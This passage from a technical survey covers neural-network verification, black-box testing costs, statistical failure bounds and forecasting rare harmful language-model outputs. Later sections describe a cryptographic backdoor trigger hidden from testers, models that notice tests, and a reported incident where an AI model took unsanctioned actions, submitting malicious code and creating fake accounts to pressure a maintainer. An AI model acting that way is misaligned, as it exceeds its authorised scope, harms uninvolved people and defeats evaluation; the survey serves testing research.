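VGG-16, the largest network, takes images of the same size as the ambulance photograph. α,β-CROWN proved 17 of its 18 specifications and found a violation of the other. It did worse on vision transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters. This is partly because the transformer benchmark's designers removed images that a simple verifier could prove or for which PGD found a violation. The number of parameters is also a poor measure of difficulty. If the allowed changes are tiny or affect only a few inputs, most ReLUs in even a large network may be stable. By contrast, the general-purpose solver in the study of Fourier operators timed out on networks with about a hundred parameters.

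SobolBox, the only black-box falsifier among the seven tools, came last. On the nine regular benchmarks it entered, it found 317 violations, compared with 803 for α,β-CROWN. Most of the violations it missed were in two benchmarks. It found 10 of 50 in the networks built from logic problems and 215 of 647 in a set of sentence classifiers with 30 inputs. On the other seven benchmarks, it found 92 of 106. Most of the violations there involved at most six inputs, so sampling without access to the weights worked well when few inputs could vary.

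The ranking doesn't show which verifier is best for a particular network. Competition teams tune their verifiers to each benchmark, but König and colleagues compared verifiers on 79 image classifiers without this tuning. No verifier was best on every problem, and different verifiers often solved different instances, so a user with enough hardware can solve more instances by running several at once.

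### Why memory remains the limit

α,β-CROWN owes much of its speed to bounding thousands of cases together on one graphics card, which requires all the data for those cases to fit in the card's memory. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of dividing the work between two cards.

Tensor parallelism splits the weights and calculation evenly between two cards. On a network with one very wide layer, it reduced peak memory per card from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB. However, the version tested uses intervals for some neurons inside the divided layers, and the resulting errors grow with depth. On networks that classify handwritten digits, the bounds changed by up to 5.6 with four layers and up to 792 with six. The ambulance margin was only 0.8, so bounds that loose would be useless.

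Fully sharded data parallelism divides only the storage of the weights. Each card keeps half of every weight matrix and assembles the full matrix just before using it. The bounds were identical to those from a single card. For wide networks, peak memory fell by 34% to 39%, for example from 16.7 to 10.2 GB for one with eight layers.

These savings disappeared when Vorobyov and Ilyushin added branch and bound. The weights of the six-layer digit network take up 1.5 MB, but processing 4,096 cases at a time required about 1.5 GB. Almost all of this was for the adjustable slopes $\alpha$, because the verifier stores separate slopes for each neuron in each case. Splitting the weights across cards saved no measurable memory and added about 4 MB of overhead per card. The larger of two CIFAR-100 networks had 95 MB of weights and more than 4 GB of slopes.

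Processing 512 cases at a time instead of 4,096 reduced the digit network's peak memory to 0.2 GB, but the verifier needs more rounds to cover the same number of cases. As a next step, Vorobyov and Ilyushin propose dividing the slopes between cards, which would make room for larger networks but not reduce the number of cases.

### Proofs about transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, are harder to bound because their attention layers multiply computed numbers by one another. Take two numbers $q$ and $k$, each between −1 and 1. Two flat surfaces always lie on or above their product:

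$$qk \le q - k + 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad qk \le k - q + 1.$$

At $q = 1$ and $k = -1$, the product is −1, the first formula gives 3, and the second gives −1. At $q = -1$ and $k = 1$, the product is still −1, but the values of the two formulas are swapped.

An earlier verifier always used the first formula. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) blend the two formulas in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* and adjust the blend for each product, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes. On six-layer transformers, their method proved robustness to changes up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier could. On TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model, the changes were up to about 2.7 times as large.

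All of these models classify reviews as positive or negative, and the proofs cover changes to one word at a time. The allowed region surrounds the word's embedding, so a proof covers replacing the word with a synonym only if the synonym's embedding also lies in that region. The method is sound but incomplete.

The results for sentence classifiers in VNN-COMP 2025 are even further from a proof about a whole language model. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks only the 4,000-parameter network that classifies the list. α,β-CROWN proved 433 of the 1,080 specifications and found violations of the other 647. Each violation is a list of numbers that the language model may not produce from any sentence. None of these results covers the text that a model generates.

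### The verified model and the deployed program

Even a complete proof may describe a different function from the one the computer runs. Take a network that adds $2^{24}$ to its input $x$, subtracts $2^{24}$ again and returns a margin of

$$m(x) = (2^{24} + x) - 2^{24} - 0.5.$$

In exact arithmetic, the margin is $x - 0.5$, so it is at least 0.4 for every $x$ between 0.9 and 1. But in single precision, the next number after $2^{24}$ is $2^{24} + 2$, so the computer rounds the first sum down to $2^{24}$ and returns −0.5 for every allowed input. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would therefore prove the specification, even though the program violates it on all of these inputs.

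A verifier can widen its bounds to allow for rounding. Here it would put the first sum between $2^{24}$ and $2^{24} + 2$ and the margin between −0.5 and 1.5, and it would correctly return "unknown". PyRAT's developers say their tool allows for rounding. But a proof that allows for rounding must also cover the order in which the deployed machine performs the operations. If the program cancels the two large numbers before adding $x$, it returns the correct positive margin. Szász and colleagues exploited this dependence on order and precision to build networks that misled every verifier they tested.

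Networks with simpler arithmetic could avoid much of the problem. König and colleagues point to work by Jia and Rinard on binarised networks, which restrict weights or neuron outputs to +1 and −1. Sums of such numbers are whole numbers, which a computer represents exactly unless they become very large. But exact arithmetic doesn't make a network robust. On the competition's binarised traffic-sign classifiers, α,β-CROWN found violations of 43 of the 45 specifications and proved none.

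Rounding also affected the competition's results. The organisers found counterexamples that violated a specification on one machine but not on another, so they scored the tools twice, once requiring an exact violation on replay and once allowing a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. The table shows how many answers in the regular track they counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample.

| Tool | Exact violation required | Tolerance of $10^{-6}$ |
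|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |

Some real errors went unpenalised under the exact rule. In one benchmark, all 50 specifications have planted violations, yet NeuralSAT reported 12 of them as proved and CORA reported 18. The organisers penalised these answers only when scoring with the tolerance. α,β-CROWN found all 50 violations, though its own team had designed the benchmark. On the CIFAR-100 networks, NNV received full marks for 190 reported proofs under the exact rule, but 19 of them counted as wrong with the tolerance. On larger networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors.

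The tolerance can also penalise a correct proof, because a margin slightly above zero may count as a violation. The organisers called for discussion of how future rounds should treat violations that appear on one machine but not another.

A query to the deployed system avoids the mismatch because it runs the real program, with its own precision, order of operations and hardware. The result may still differ on another machine if the margin is very close to zero. A falsifier can reduce this risk by continuing to search after the first violation until it finds a margin well below zero.

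## What changes as networks grow

People call a network large when it has many parameters (the numbers set by training), takes many input values, or has learned an intricate function, whose output changes sharply or often as the input changes. With more parameters, each query takes more computation and exact verification becomes harder. The number of queries depends instead on how intricate the function is and, for some tasks, on how many input values the network takes.

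### Changing one kind of size at a time

The one-input network with a narrow dip shows that each kind of size can change while the other two stay the same. It has three ReLUs, and violations fill 1% of its input range.

Copying each ReLU in a three-ReLU network and halving the weights on the outputs of both copies gives a six-ReLU network that computes exactly the same function. Every black-box search therefore takes as many queries as before, though each query takes about twice the computation. A verifier that treats every ReLU separately has up to 64 on/off combinations to consider instead of 8.

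We can add inputs by giving the network nine more that it ignores. Making the dip 100 times as narrow and its sides 100 times as steep makes the function more intricate, which requires new weights but no extra ReLUs or inputs.

| Change to the network | Random queries for a 95% chance of a violation | Queries to rule out a violation, given the Lipschitz constant and margins of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 299 | 100 |
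| Twice as many ReLUs | 299 | 100 |
| Nine more inputs, all ignored | 299 | $10^{20}$ |
| Dip 100 times as narrow | about 30,000 | 10,000 |

Intricacy can be measured in several ways. The Lipschitz constant describes how steep the function is. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure how sharply the decision boundary bends. At each point of the boundary, they find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it. The curvature is $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the smallest of these balls along the whole boundary, and a flat boundary has a curvature of zero. Głuch and Urbanke measure how much the boundary varies with the training data. It can vary a lot even with two inputs, as in their nearest-neighbour example.

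A network with more parameters can represent a more intricate function. Whether it does so depends on its training.

### Parameters and the price of a query

Meunier, Atif and Teytaud (2019), in *Yet Another but More Efficient Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, ran the same searches on several ImageNet classifiers. VGG-16 has about 138 million parameters and ResNet-50 about 26 million, and both take 224-by-224-pixel photographs. One search averaged 163 queries on ResNet-50 and 86 on VGG-16. VGG-16 needed fewer queries in all eight variants they ran. But each query to VGG-16 takes roughly four times as much computation, so its 86 queries used about twice as much in total as ResNet-50's 163.

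Inception-v3 has about as many parameters as ResNet-50, yet the same search needed an average of 466 queries on it. Meunier and colleagues suggest that Inception-v3's mixture of filter sizes makes their search's blocky changes less effective. Three networks are too few to establish a trend, but design evidently mattered more here than the number of parameters.

### More inputs, closer violations

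As a network's input dimension grows, the number of queries needed for a proof by covering grows exponentially, and the number needed for a full finite-difference estimate grows proportionally. It is less clear how input dimension affects the number of queries needed to find a violation.

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) tested seven general-purpose optimisers, including several evolutionary algorithms, on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072 colour values, and ImageNet photographs, which had 150,528. Each search could run for 500 rounds and test 500 candidates per round. The table shows the range of success rates across the seven optimisers when the search applied a small penalty to the size of the change to the photograph.

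| Largest change per colour value (scale 0 to 1) | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0% to 4% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 26% to 61% | 50% to 90% |
| 0.2 | 53% to 97% | 85% to 100% |

At the two larger limits, every optimiser did better on the images with 49 times as many inputs. Zarzecki and Arabas attribute this to the higher dimension and the larger number of labels, since a classifier with 1,000 labels usually has a closer runner-up than one with 10. The two networks also had different designs, so the test can't separate these causes.

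The zero success rate on ImageNet at the smallest limit is weak evidence that high dimension makes the search harder. The published percentages are consistent with samples of 77 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images. If the true success rate on ImageNet were 2.6%, a typical CIFAR-10 figure at that limit, a search would still fail on all 20 images 59% of the time. The optimisers also contributed little in some settings. Without the size penalty, nearly every success seems to have come in the first round, which starts from random noise.

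Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, ran a better-controlled test, though they used a gradient attack and did not count queries. They shrank the same images to four sizes, from 64 to 400 pixels a side, and trained 192 networks, each on one size. They then measured the mean squared change per colour value needed to fool the most robust network at each size on 90% of images. From the smallest size to the largest, this fell by a factor of about 6 on photographs of food and more than 20 on AI-generated images, where the task was to identify the generator. The largest images have 39 times as many colour values, so the total squared change still grew, but each value had to move less because the change was spread over more of them.

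*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives a mathematical reason. Changing every colour value by $\varepsilon$ in the right direction lowers a linear margin by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of its absolute slopes. The paper proves that, in common networks before training, this sum grows as $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ inputs. With 49 times as many inputs, the same change per value would lower the margin seven times as much.

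Extra inputs don't necessarily make a network more vulnerable. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) describes handwritten digits enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. A classifier trained normally on the enlarged digits was far easier to fool than one trained on the originals. But a developer could average each block to recover the small image and then use the original classifier, which would be just as robust once the permitted distance was scaled to the larger image. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, which have about as many inputs as the enlarged digits but more complex content, was even easier to fool.

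Two other experiments suggest that the number of inputs is only part of the explanation. In *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024), raising the resolution of photographs of dogs and churches made a classifier more vulnerable, although the number of independent ways the photographs varied hardly changed. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports that robustness generally fell as images grew, but very small images also reduced it under most attacks.

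### When the number of inputs cancels out

With more inputs, a gradient is harder to estimate but more small effects add up, and for a linear margin the two can cancel. Suppose a search estimates the gradient $g$ from $n$ random directions, then moves every colour value by the full permitted amount $\varepsilon$ according to the sign of its estimated slope. If the slopes are similar in size and $n$ is much smaller than $d$, this brings a margin of $M$ down to zero when

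$$n \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\left(\frac{M}{\varepsilon\,\lVert g \rVert}\right)^2.$$

The formula for the number of queries does not include the number of inputs. In the ambulance example, with a margin of 0.8, a limit of 8/255 and slopes of size 0.005, the gradient has length 1.94 and the search needs about 270 queries.

The result changes if the specification limits the total distance $R$, the square root of the sum of all the squared changes. The search then needs

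$$n \approx d\left(\frac{M}{R\,\lVert g \rVert}\right)^2$$

queries, which is proportional to the number of inputs. If the limit is five times the distance to the nearest violation, that comes to about 120 queries for 3,072 inputs and 6,000 for 150,528.

Both formulas assume a constant gradient throughout the permitted region. On a more intricate function, the gradient changes along the way, so the search has to estimate it again. Javeri and colleagues point out that each additional step raises the search's query count.

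### Tiles and wave patterns

A search can avoid many of the extra queries that high dimension requires by changing many colour values together. It can divide the image into square tiles and change all the pixels in a tile by the same amount. With a 30-by-30 grid and a separate change for each colour, the ambulance photograph has 2,700 searchable values instead of 150,528. Alternatively, the search can add only broad wave patterns. Like SignHunter's group flips, both methods rely on neighbouring slopes having the same sign.

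Meunier and colleagues varied the grid size while keeping the network the same, which shows the effect of searching more values. CMA-ES draws groups of candidates from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards the best ones. Powell's method, an older optimiser, has a start-up phase whose length is proportional to the number of searched values. The study's means cover only successful searches.

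| Network | Search | Grid | Success rate | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | CMA-ES | 30 by 30 | 98.9% | 589 |
| Inception-v3 | CMA-ES | 50 by 50 | 99.2% | 630 |
| Inception-v3 | Powell | 30 by 30 | 14.4% | 4,889 |
| Inception-v3 | Powell | 50 by 50 | 7.3% | 4,578 |
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | CMA-ES | 10 by 10 | 30.4% | 363 |
| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | CMA-ES | 20 by 20 | 40.2% | 1,676 |
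| Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network | CMA-ES | 32 by 32 (every pixel) | 40.2% | 2,311 |

On Inception-v3, nearly tripling the number of tiles raised CMA-ES's mean query count by only 7%, but it halved the success rate of Powell's method. Random tiled noise succeeded on 38% of images, more than Powell's method did. On the adversarially trained network, using ten times as many tiles raised CMA-ES's mean query count more than sixfold. Part of that rise comes from difficult images that the coarse search never solved, which are therefore excluded from its mean.

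Restricting the search left these images unsolved. With the same budget of 20,000 queries, searches on the 10-by-10 grid found about a quarter fewer violations than searches on the finer grids. The successful searches on the 10-by-10 grid averaged only 363 queries, so a larger budget would probably not have helped much.

A restricted search can also miss every violation. Suppose the slopes in the ambulance photograph all have size 0.005 but alternate in sign like the squares of a chessboard. Changing each colour value in the right direction would lower the margin from 0.8 to about −22.8. But if every tile contains equally many positive and negative slopes, their effects cancel under any tiled change, and every query would return 0.8.

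Fawzi and colleagues calculated that when a search covers $m$ randomly chosen directions out of $d$, the nearest violation it can reach is typically about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as far away as the nearest one overall. If the search covers 1% of the dimensions, that is about ten times as far, which may still be close enough to count. Their proof requires a nearly flat boundary. For a 1% search, the radius of curvature must be at least about 500 times the distance to the nearest violation overall. Tiles do better than random directions if neighbouring slopes agree and worse if they alternate.

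### Natural changes to a photograph

A tester can also search over changes that might occur in the world, as GeoRobust does with rotations and shifts. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over written editing instructions. Each round works as follows:

1. A language model that can read images proposes three edits, one to the background, one to the weather or atmosphere, and one to materials or colours.
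2. An image editor makes each edit, and the tester queries the classifier on the results.
3. The search combines the best edit with the others, one at a time, and keeps a combination if it lowers the margin.
4. The language model receives the scores and uses them to propose the next edits.

When the classifier makes a mistake, the language model checks that the main object is still there and that the edit looks plausible. The search stops after 100 queries.

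On eight classifiers, the search succeeded on 78% to 98% of photographs, and successful searches averaged 6 to 14 queries. If every failed search used all 100 queries allowed, the average was between 8 and 43 queries per violation found. Parameter count explains only some of that range. Inception-v3, ResNet-50 and Vision Mamba-Small each have roughly 25 million parameters, but they required 8, 15 and 21 queries per violation. Three networks with 86 to 98 million parameters required 25 to 43, but they are also newer designs than Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, so their size may not be the reason they required more.

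The query count excludes most of the computation. With the language model and image editor, the search took 26 seconds per photograph on a high-end graphics card. A small classifier that handles 5,000 images a second could answer 130,000 queries in that time. Violations are also harder to check than usual, because running the edited image through the classifier again can confirm the error but not whether the edit was allowed. Song and colleagues used a language model to judge whether it was.

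The two adversarially trained networks were the easiest to fool, at 96% and 98%. Their training had prepared them for small pixel changes, which evidently gave little protection against a new background or different weather. Conversely, a search over these edits cannot find violations that depend on fine pixel patterns, and it does not cover new camera angles.

### Text inputs

With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, there are $V^n$ sequences of length $n$. If $V$ is 100,000, there are $10^{20}$ sequences of four tokens and $10^{100}$ of twenty.

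Proving a specification by querying every allowed sequence is infeasible. However, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that any sound black-box verifier may, in the worst case, need a number of queries proportional to the number of allowed sequences, since the only violation could be the last sequence tried.

A Lipschitz constant doesn't help when the input is text, because changing a single letter, as in "now" to "not", can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Agarwal and colleagues note that Lipschitz bounds apply to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model, rather than to the text. Trying every replacement of just one token in a 20-token prompt takes about two million queries. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, those queries would cost about $40,000 if each answer were 500 tokens long.

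This limit applies only to proof. The number of random samples needed to find a violation depends on the share of prompts that cause one, not on the total number of prompts. A tester can also restrict the prompts to a template. Three blanks with 20 options each give 8,000 prompts, few enough to try them all if the model always answers the same prompt the same way. As with a grid of tiles, the tester will miss any violation outside the template.

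Agarwal and colleagues propose approximating a transformer with a weighted automaton, a simpler machine that has a finite number of states and can be analysed with existing methods. Their construction covers a one-layer transformer and requires its output for every combination of an input's beginning and ending, each up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two tokens for each part, there are about $10^{20}$ combinations. They have not tried the method on real transformers.

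### How the methods scale

The table assumes that only one kind of size changes at a time. Label-only search scales much like score-based search but usually starts from a higher query count. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that an attack typically takes dozens of queries with scores and thousands with labels alone, although DPAttack needs far fewer on ordinary classifiers.

| Method | More parameters | More inputs | More intricate function |
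|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Same number of queries, each more expensive | No change if violations keep the same share of the inputs; exponential growth if they are narrow in every direction | More queries if violations fill a smaller share |
| Score-based search | Same number of queries, each more expensive | Proportional growth for finite differences; for random directions, between no growth and proportional growth on a linear margin, depending on the limit | More steps and restarts, each with new queries |
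| Gradient search | Same number of steps, each with more computation and memory | Still one backward pass per step, though each pass may take longer | More steps and restarts, and more local minima |
| Exact verification | No queries, but more memory and up to twice as many cases for each extra unstable ReLU | Looser bounds and more unstable ReLUs when more inputs can vary | More cases to split before the bounds are tight enough |

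## What can be concluded when no violation is found

Concluding that a network is safe because 3,000 queries found no violation requires three assumptions. The first is that 3,000 queries would have revealed a violation if the failure rate were high enough to matter. The second is that the test inputs resemble those the network will receive in use, and the third is that the network behaves the same way in a test as it does elsewhere.

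### What random queries can rule out

If the tester drew the queries independently at random and each had probability $p$ of showing a violation, the chance that all $n$ were clean is $(1-p)^n$. The tester can rule out every value of $p$ for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

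After 3,000 queries without a violation, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, or a million failures in a billion uses. The table lists the cost of stronger bounds, at 2.8 cents per short call to Claude Fable 5.2.

| Clean queries | 95% bound on the failure rate | Possible failures in a billion uses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million | $8.40 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million | $84 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 | $84,000 |
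| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 | $84 million |

For agents, at the average of $48.41 per run in the terminal benchmark, even the 0.1% bound would cost about $145,000.

The 95% confidence level means that if the network's true failure rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no violation. The probability that this particular network's failure rate is below 0.1% also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before testing.

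The bound requires fresh queries. A developer who finds a failure, retrains the network and reruns the same 3,000 queries can't use it, because the network has been fitted to the test. It also gives little assurance against attackers, who don't choose inputs at random. In the ten-input network with a narrow dip, violations fill only $10^{-20}$ of the input region, so the bound of 0.1% is correct, but an attacker who knows where the dip is needs only one query to find a violation.

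### Why a failed adaptive search gives no such bound

A local search chooses each query near earlier ones, so its queries aren't independent. For example, a network with one input between 0 and 1 might have a margin that falls from 0.6 at 0 to 0.2 at 0.4, rises to 1 at 0.8 and then falls to −1 at 1. Every input above 0.9 is a violation, so violations make up 10% of the range. A local search that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.4 and stays there. It can make 3,000 queries without finding a violation, although 29 random queries would have a 95% chance of finding one.

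Independent random restarts support a weaker conclusion. If 60 restarts of 50 queries each all fail, the tester can treat each restart as one trial and conclude, with 95% confidence, that a restart succeeds at most about 5% of the time. The same bound applies to the share of violating inputs, because a restart that begins on a violation succeeds immediately. These 3,000 queries give a bound of 5%, compared with 0.1% for the same number of random queries.

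The earlier argument about an isolated dip gives only an upper limit on an adaptive search's chance of success. To draw a conclusion from a failed search, a tester needs a lower limit on that chance.

Testers can estimate a search's chance of finding a violation, if one exists, by running it on networks with known violations. SobolBox, for example, found 10 of the 50 violations planted in the competition's logic-problem networks. If a tester initially thinks a similar network has a 50% chance of containing a violation, a SobolBox search that finds nothing lowers that chance only to 44%. If a search that finds 95% of known violations found nothing, the chance would fall to 5%. Both estimates assume that unknown violations are as easy to find as the planted ones.

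*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that searches optimised to find failures may find violations too rare ever to occur in use, or miss common ones because they search the wrong kind of input.

### Testing whether violations are rare enough

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua et al., 2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that uses random queries to decide whether the share of violating inputs is at most a threshold $\theta$. The user chooses a tolerance $\tau$ and an error probability $\eta$. With probability at least $1-\eta$, the tool returns "yes" if the true share is at most $\theta$ and "no" if it is above $\theta + \tau$. If the share is between these two values, either result is acceptable.

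The simplest method estimates the share directly, which takes more than

$$\frac{12 \ln(1/\eta)}{\tau^2}$$

queries. With a threshold of 10%, a tolerance of 0.1 percentage points and 99% confidence, that is over 55 million. Baluta and colleagues calculate that this would take more than 1,083 hours of computation on a graphics card for a network with 152 layers. A small classifier that handles 5,000 images a second would need about three hours.

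The count is so high because the method must distinguish 10% from 10.1%. If the network has no violations, 44 queries are enough to show with 99% confidence that the share is below 10%. PROVERO reduces the count by varying the settings of its tests internally, and it handled large networks within an hour. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (Meel, 2019) describes an earlier tool that also estimated how many inputs violate a specification, but it worked on binarised networks.

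PROVERO's guarantee assumes independent samples and a network that carries nothing over from one query to the next. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations would break the second condition.

The share of violations also doesn't determine the distance to the nearest one. One classifier may have no violation close to an image but misclassify most of the region further out, while another misclassifies only a tiny patch beside the image. Baluta and colleagues nevertheless found that the two were related in practice. For each image, the largest permitted change at which violations remained rare correlated strongly with the distance found by standard gradient attacks. This measure can therefore help to compare two networks, but it can miss a tiny patch of violations close to an image, which is all an attacker needs.

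### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee against attackers by replacing the original classifier with a smoothed one. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the original network on all of them and returns the most common label. Averaging limits how quickly each label's probability can change as the image changes, and queries cannot establish such a limit for an ordinary network.

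Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the original network returns the top label on at least a share $q$ of noisy copies, where $q$ is above one half. Then no change shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

can alter the smoothed label. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares.

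Suppose that $\sigma = 0.25$ and the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies of the ambulance photograph as "ambulance". By the 3/n bound, $q$ is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, so $R$ is 0.69. If it classified 100,000 noisy copies the same way, $R$ would rise only to 1.00. Changing every colour value by 8/255 moves the photograph a distance of 12.2, far outside either radius. A radius of 1.00 allows every value to change at once by only about two-thirds of a colour step.

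The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still have a violation very close to the photograph, in a region too small to affect the most common label. To get the protection, a developer must deploy the smoothed version and run the network many times on each image. When choosing a network to smooth, Baluta and colleagues recommend the one with the smaller share of violations under noise, even if its nearest violation is closer.

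### Conformal prediction

According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the statistical method that NNV can use on larger networks is based on conformal prediction. In the simplest form of this technique, a tester draws $n$ random inputs and records their margins. If another input comes from the same distribution, its margin is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $n+1$ margins, so its chance of being the lowest is $1/(n+1)$. After 999 samples with a lowest margin of 0.2, the chance that the next input's margin is below 0.2 is at most 0.1%, whatever the shape of the network.

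That 0.1% is an average over all the samples the tester might have drawn. For 95% confidence about the sample actually drawn, the earlier calculation gives 0.3%. This result is more informative than a count of clean queries because it concerns a margin of 0.2 instead of zero, so it shows how far the network is from a violation.

Guarantees like PROVERO's apply to inputs drawn from the sampled distribution. They don't rule out a rare violation that an attacker could search for.

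### Forecasting failures from near misses

The 3/n bound depends only on the number of clean queries, although some come closer to failure than others. A language model that refuses a dangerous request 999,999 times may comply on the next attempt. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. They use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small set of prompts to predict the highest in a larger set.

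The method assumes that the negative logarithm of the highest elicitation probability follows a power law in the number of prompts. Suppose the top 1% of test prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least $10^{-8}$, and the top 0.1% have at least $10^{-4}$. Between these two groups, the negative base-10 logarithm of the threshold halves from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with each tenfold increase in prompts, the highest probability will be about $10^{-2}$ among 10,000 prompts and about $10^{-1}$ among 100,000. The method fits the trend to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test.

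Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others, on Anthropic models from 2024. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Low forecasts are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts, the 28% outside a factor of ten were off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

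Most of these experiments used the model's word probabilities, which require only one pass per prompt but are not available to every tester. When Jones and colleagues used only the model's visible answers, they ran each prompt 100 times, or 500 times when few prompts had produced the behaviour. At 100 calls per prompt, a test of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 calls, so it saves queries only if the model will answer far more than 100,000 prompts once deployed. They tested extrapolation over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas widely used models answer billions of prompts.

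A harmful answer can be likely across many prompts even if each prompt rarely produces one. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 0.003% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 95%. The forecasts can include this combined risk, but they assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Users who adapt their prompts after each refusal would break that assumption.

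### Inputs that are rare in tests and common in use

A self-driving car may pass thousands of tests on dry roads and then go to a customer who drives mostly in snow. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* models such cases with a trigger, a condition under which the system becomes unsafe. The trigger occurs with probability $\varepsilon$ in testing and a higher probability $\delta$ in use.

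By the earlier formula for random sampling, a tester needs about $\ln(1/\eta)/\varepsilon$ queries to see the trigger with probability $1-\eta$, or 2,996 for a 95% chance if $\varepsilon = 0.001$. The theorem states that this many queries are necessary, but its proof shows only that they are sufficient, and the exact minimum for 95% is 2,995. This is the $3/n$ bound solved for $n$, and it limits only the trigger's probability in testing. After 3,000 queries without a violation, $\varepsilon$ is probably below 0.1%, but $\delta$ could be 50%.

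The paper also bounds how accurately anyone can estimate the harm in use. Let $G$ be the difference in expected harm, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs with and without the trigger. For a passive tester, who draws $m$ random inputs from the test distribution, the worst-case average error is at least

$$\frac{\delta G}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m.$$

Suppose one test drive in 10,000 includes snow, half the customer's drives do, and the unsafe car always fails in snow. After 1,000 test drives, the bound is 11 percentage points. About 90% of such 1,000-drive tests include no snow, so their results are the same whether or not the car can handle snow. No statistical method can do well while the expected number of trigger hits, $m\varepsilon$, is small.

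An adaptive tester can choose any input, and the corresponding bound is much lower:

$$\frac{\varepsilon G}{4}(1-m\varepsilon).$$

In the same example, the adaptive bound is about 0.002 percentage points, 5,000 times smaller than the passive bound. The proof places the trigger by a random rule, so that every new query has the same chance of hitting it. But a trigger placed this way is, on average, as rare in use as in testing, so $\varepsilon$ replaces $\delta$ in the formula. An adaptive tester of a real car can also deliberately drive it in snow, if someone thinks to test that condition.

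Neither bound relies on cryptography, but the paper needs a cryptographic assumption to show that a trigger can be hidden from an adaptive tester and still occur constantly in use. The construction uses a trapdoor one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, $x$ and $\pi$, and the model becomes unsafe when $f(\pi) = x$. If each part has 128 bits, a random pair satisfies this with probability $2^{-128}$. Someone with the key can calculate a matching $\pi$ for every $x$ and so trigger the failure every time.

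Nobody has proved that such functions exist, although much of cryptography assumes they do. The result also requires that the tester cannot compute $f$, because otherwise they could pick any $\pi$, calculate $x = f(\pi)$ and trigger the failure with one query. The construction describes a deliberately planted backdoor better than an accidental weakness, such as a failure triggered by snow. The paper acknowledges that its worst cases do not show that ordinary trained models contain triggers.

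As a remedy, the paper proposes a probe that reads the model's internal state to detect whether the trigger is active. If the probe is right 90% of the time, both when the trigger is active and when it is not, the paper's formula requires about 62,000 inputs from testing and as many from actual use to estimate the harm to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But a tester who has inputs from actual use and can score the harm in each output could get the same precision by running the model on about 740 of them and averaging the scores, so the main benefit in this comparison comes from the realistic inputs rather than the probe.

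### Models that notice a test

A language model may also respond to signs that it is being tested. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to an uninvolved software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code.

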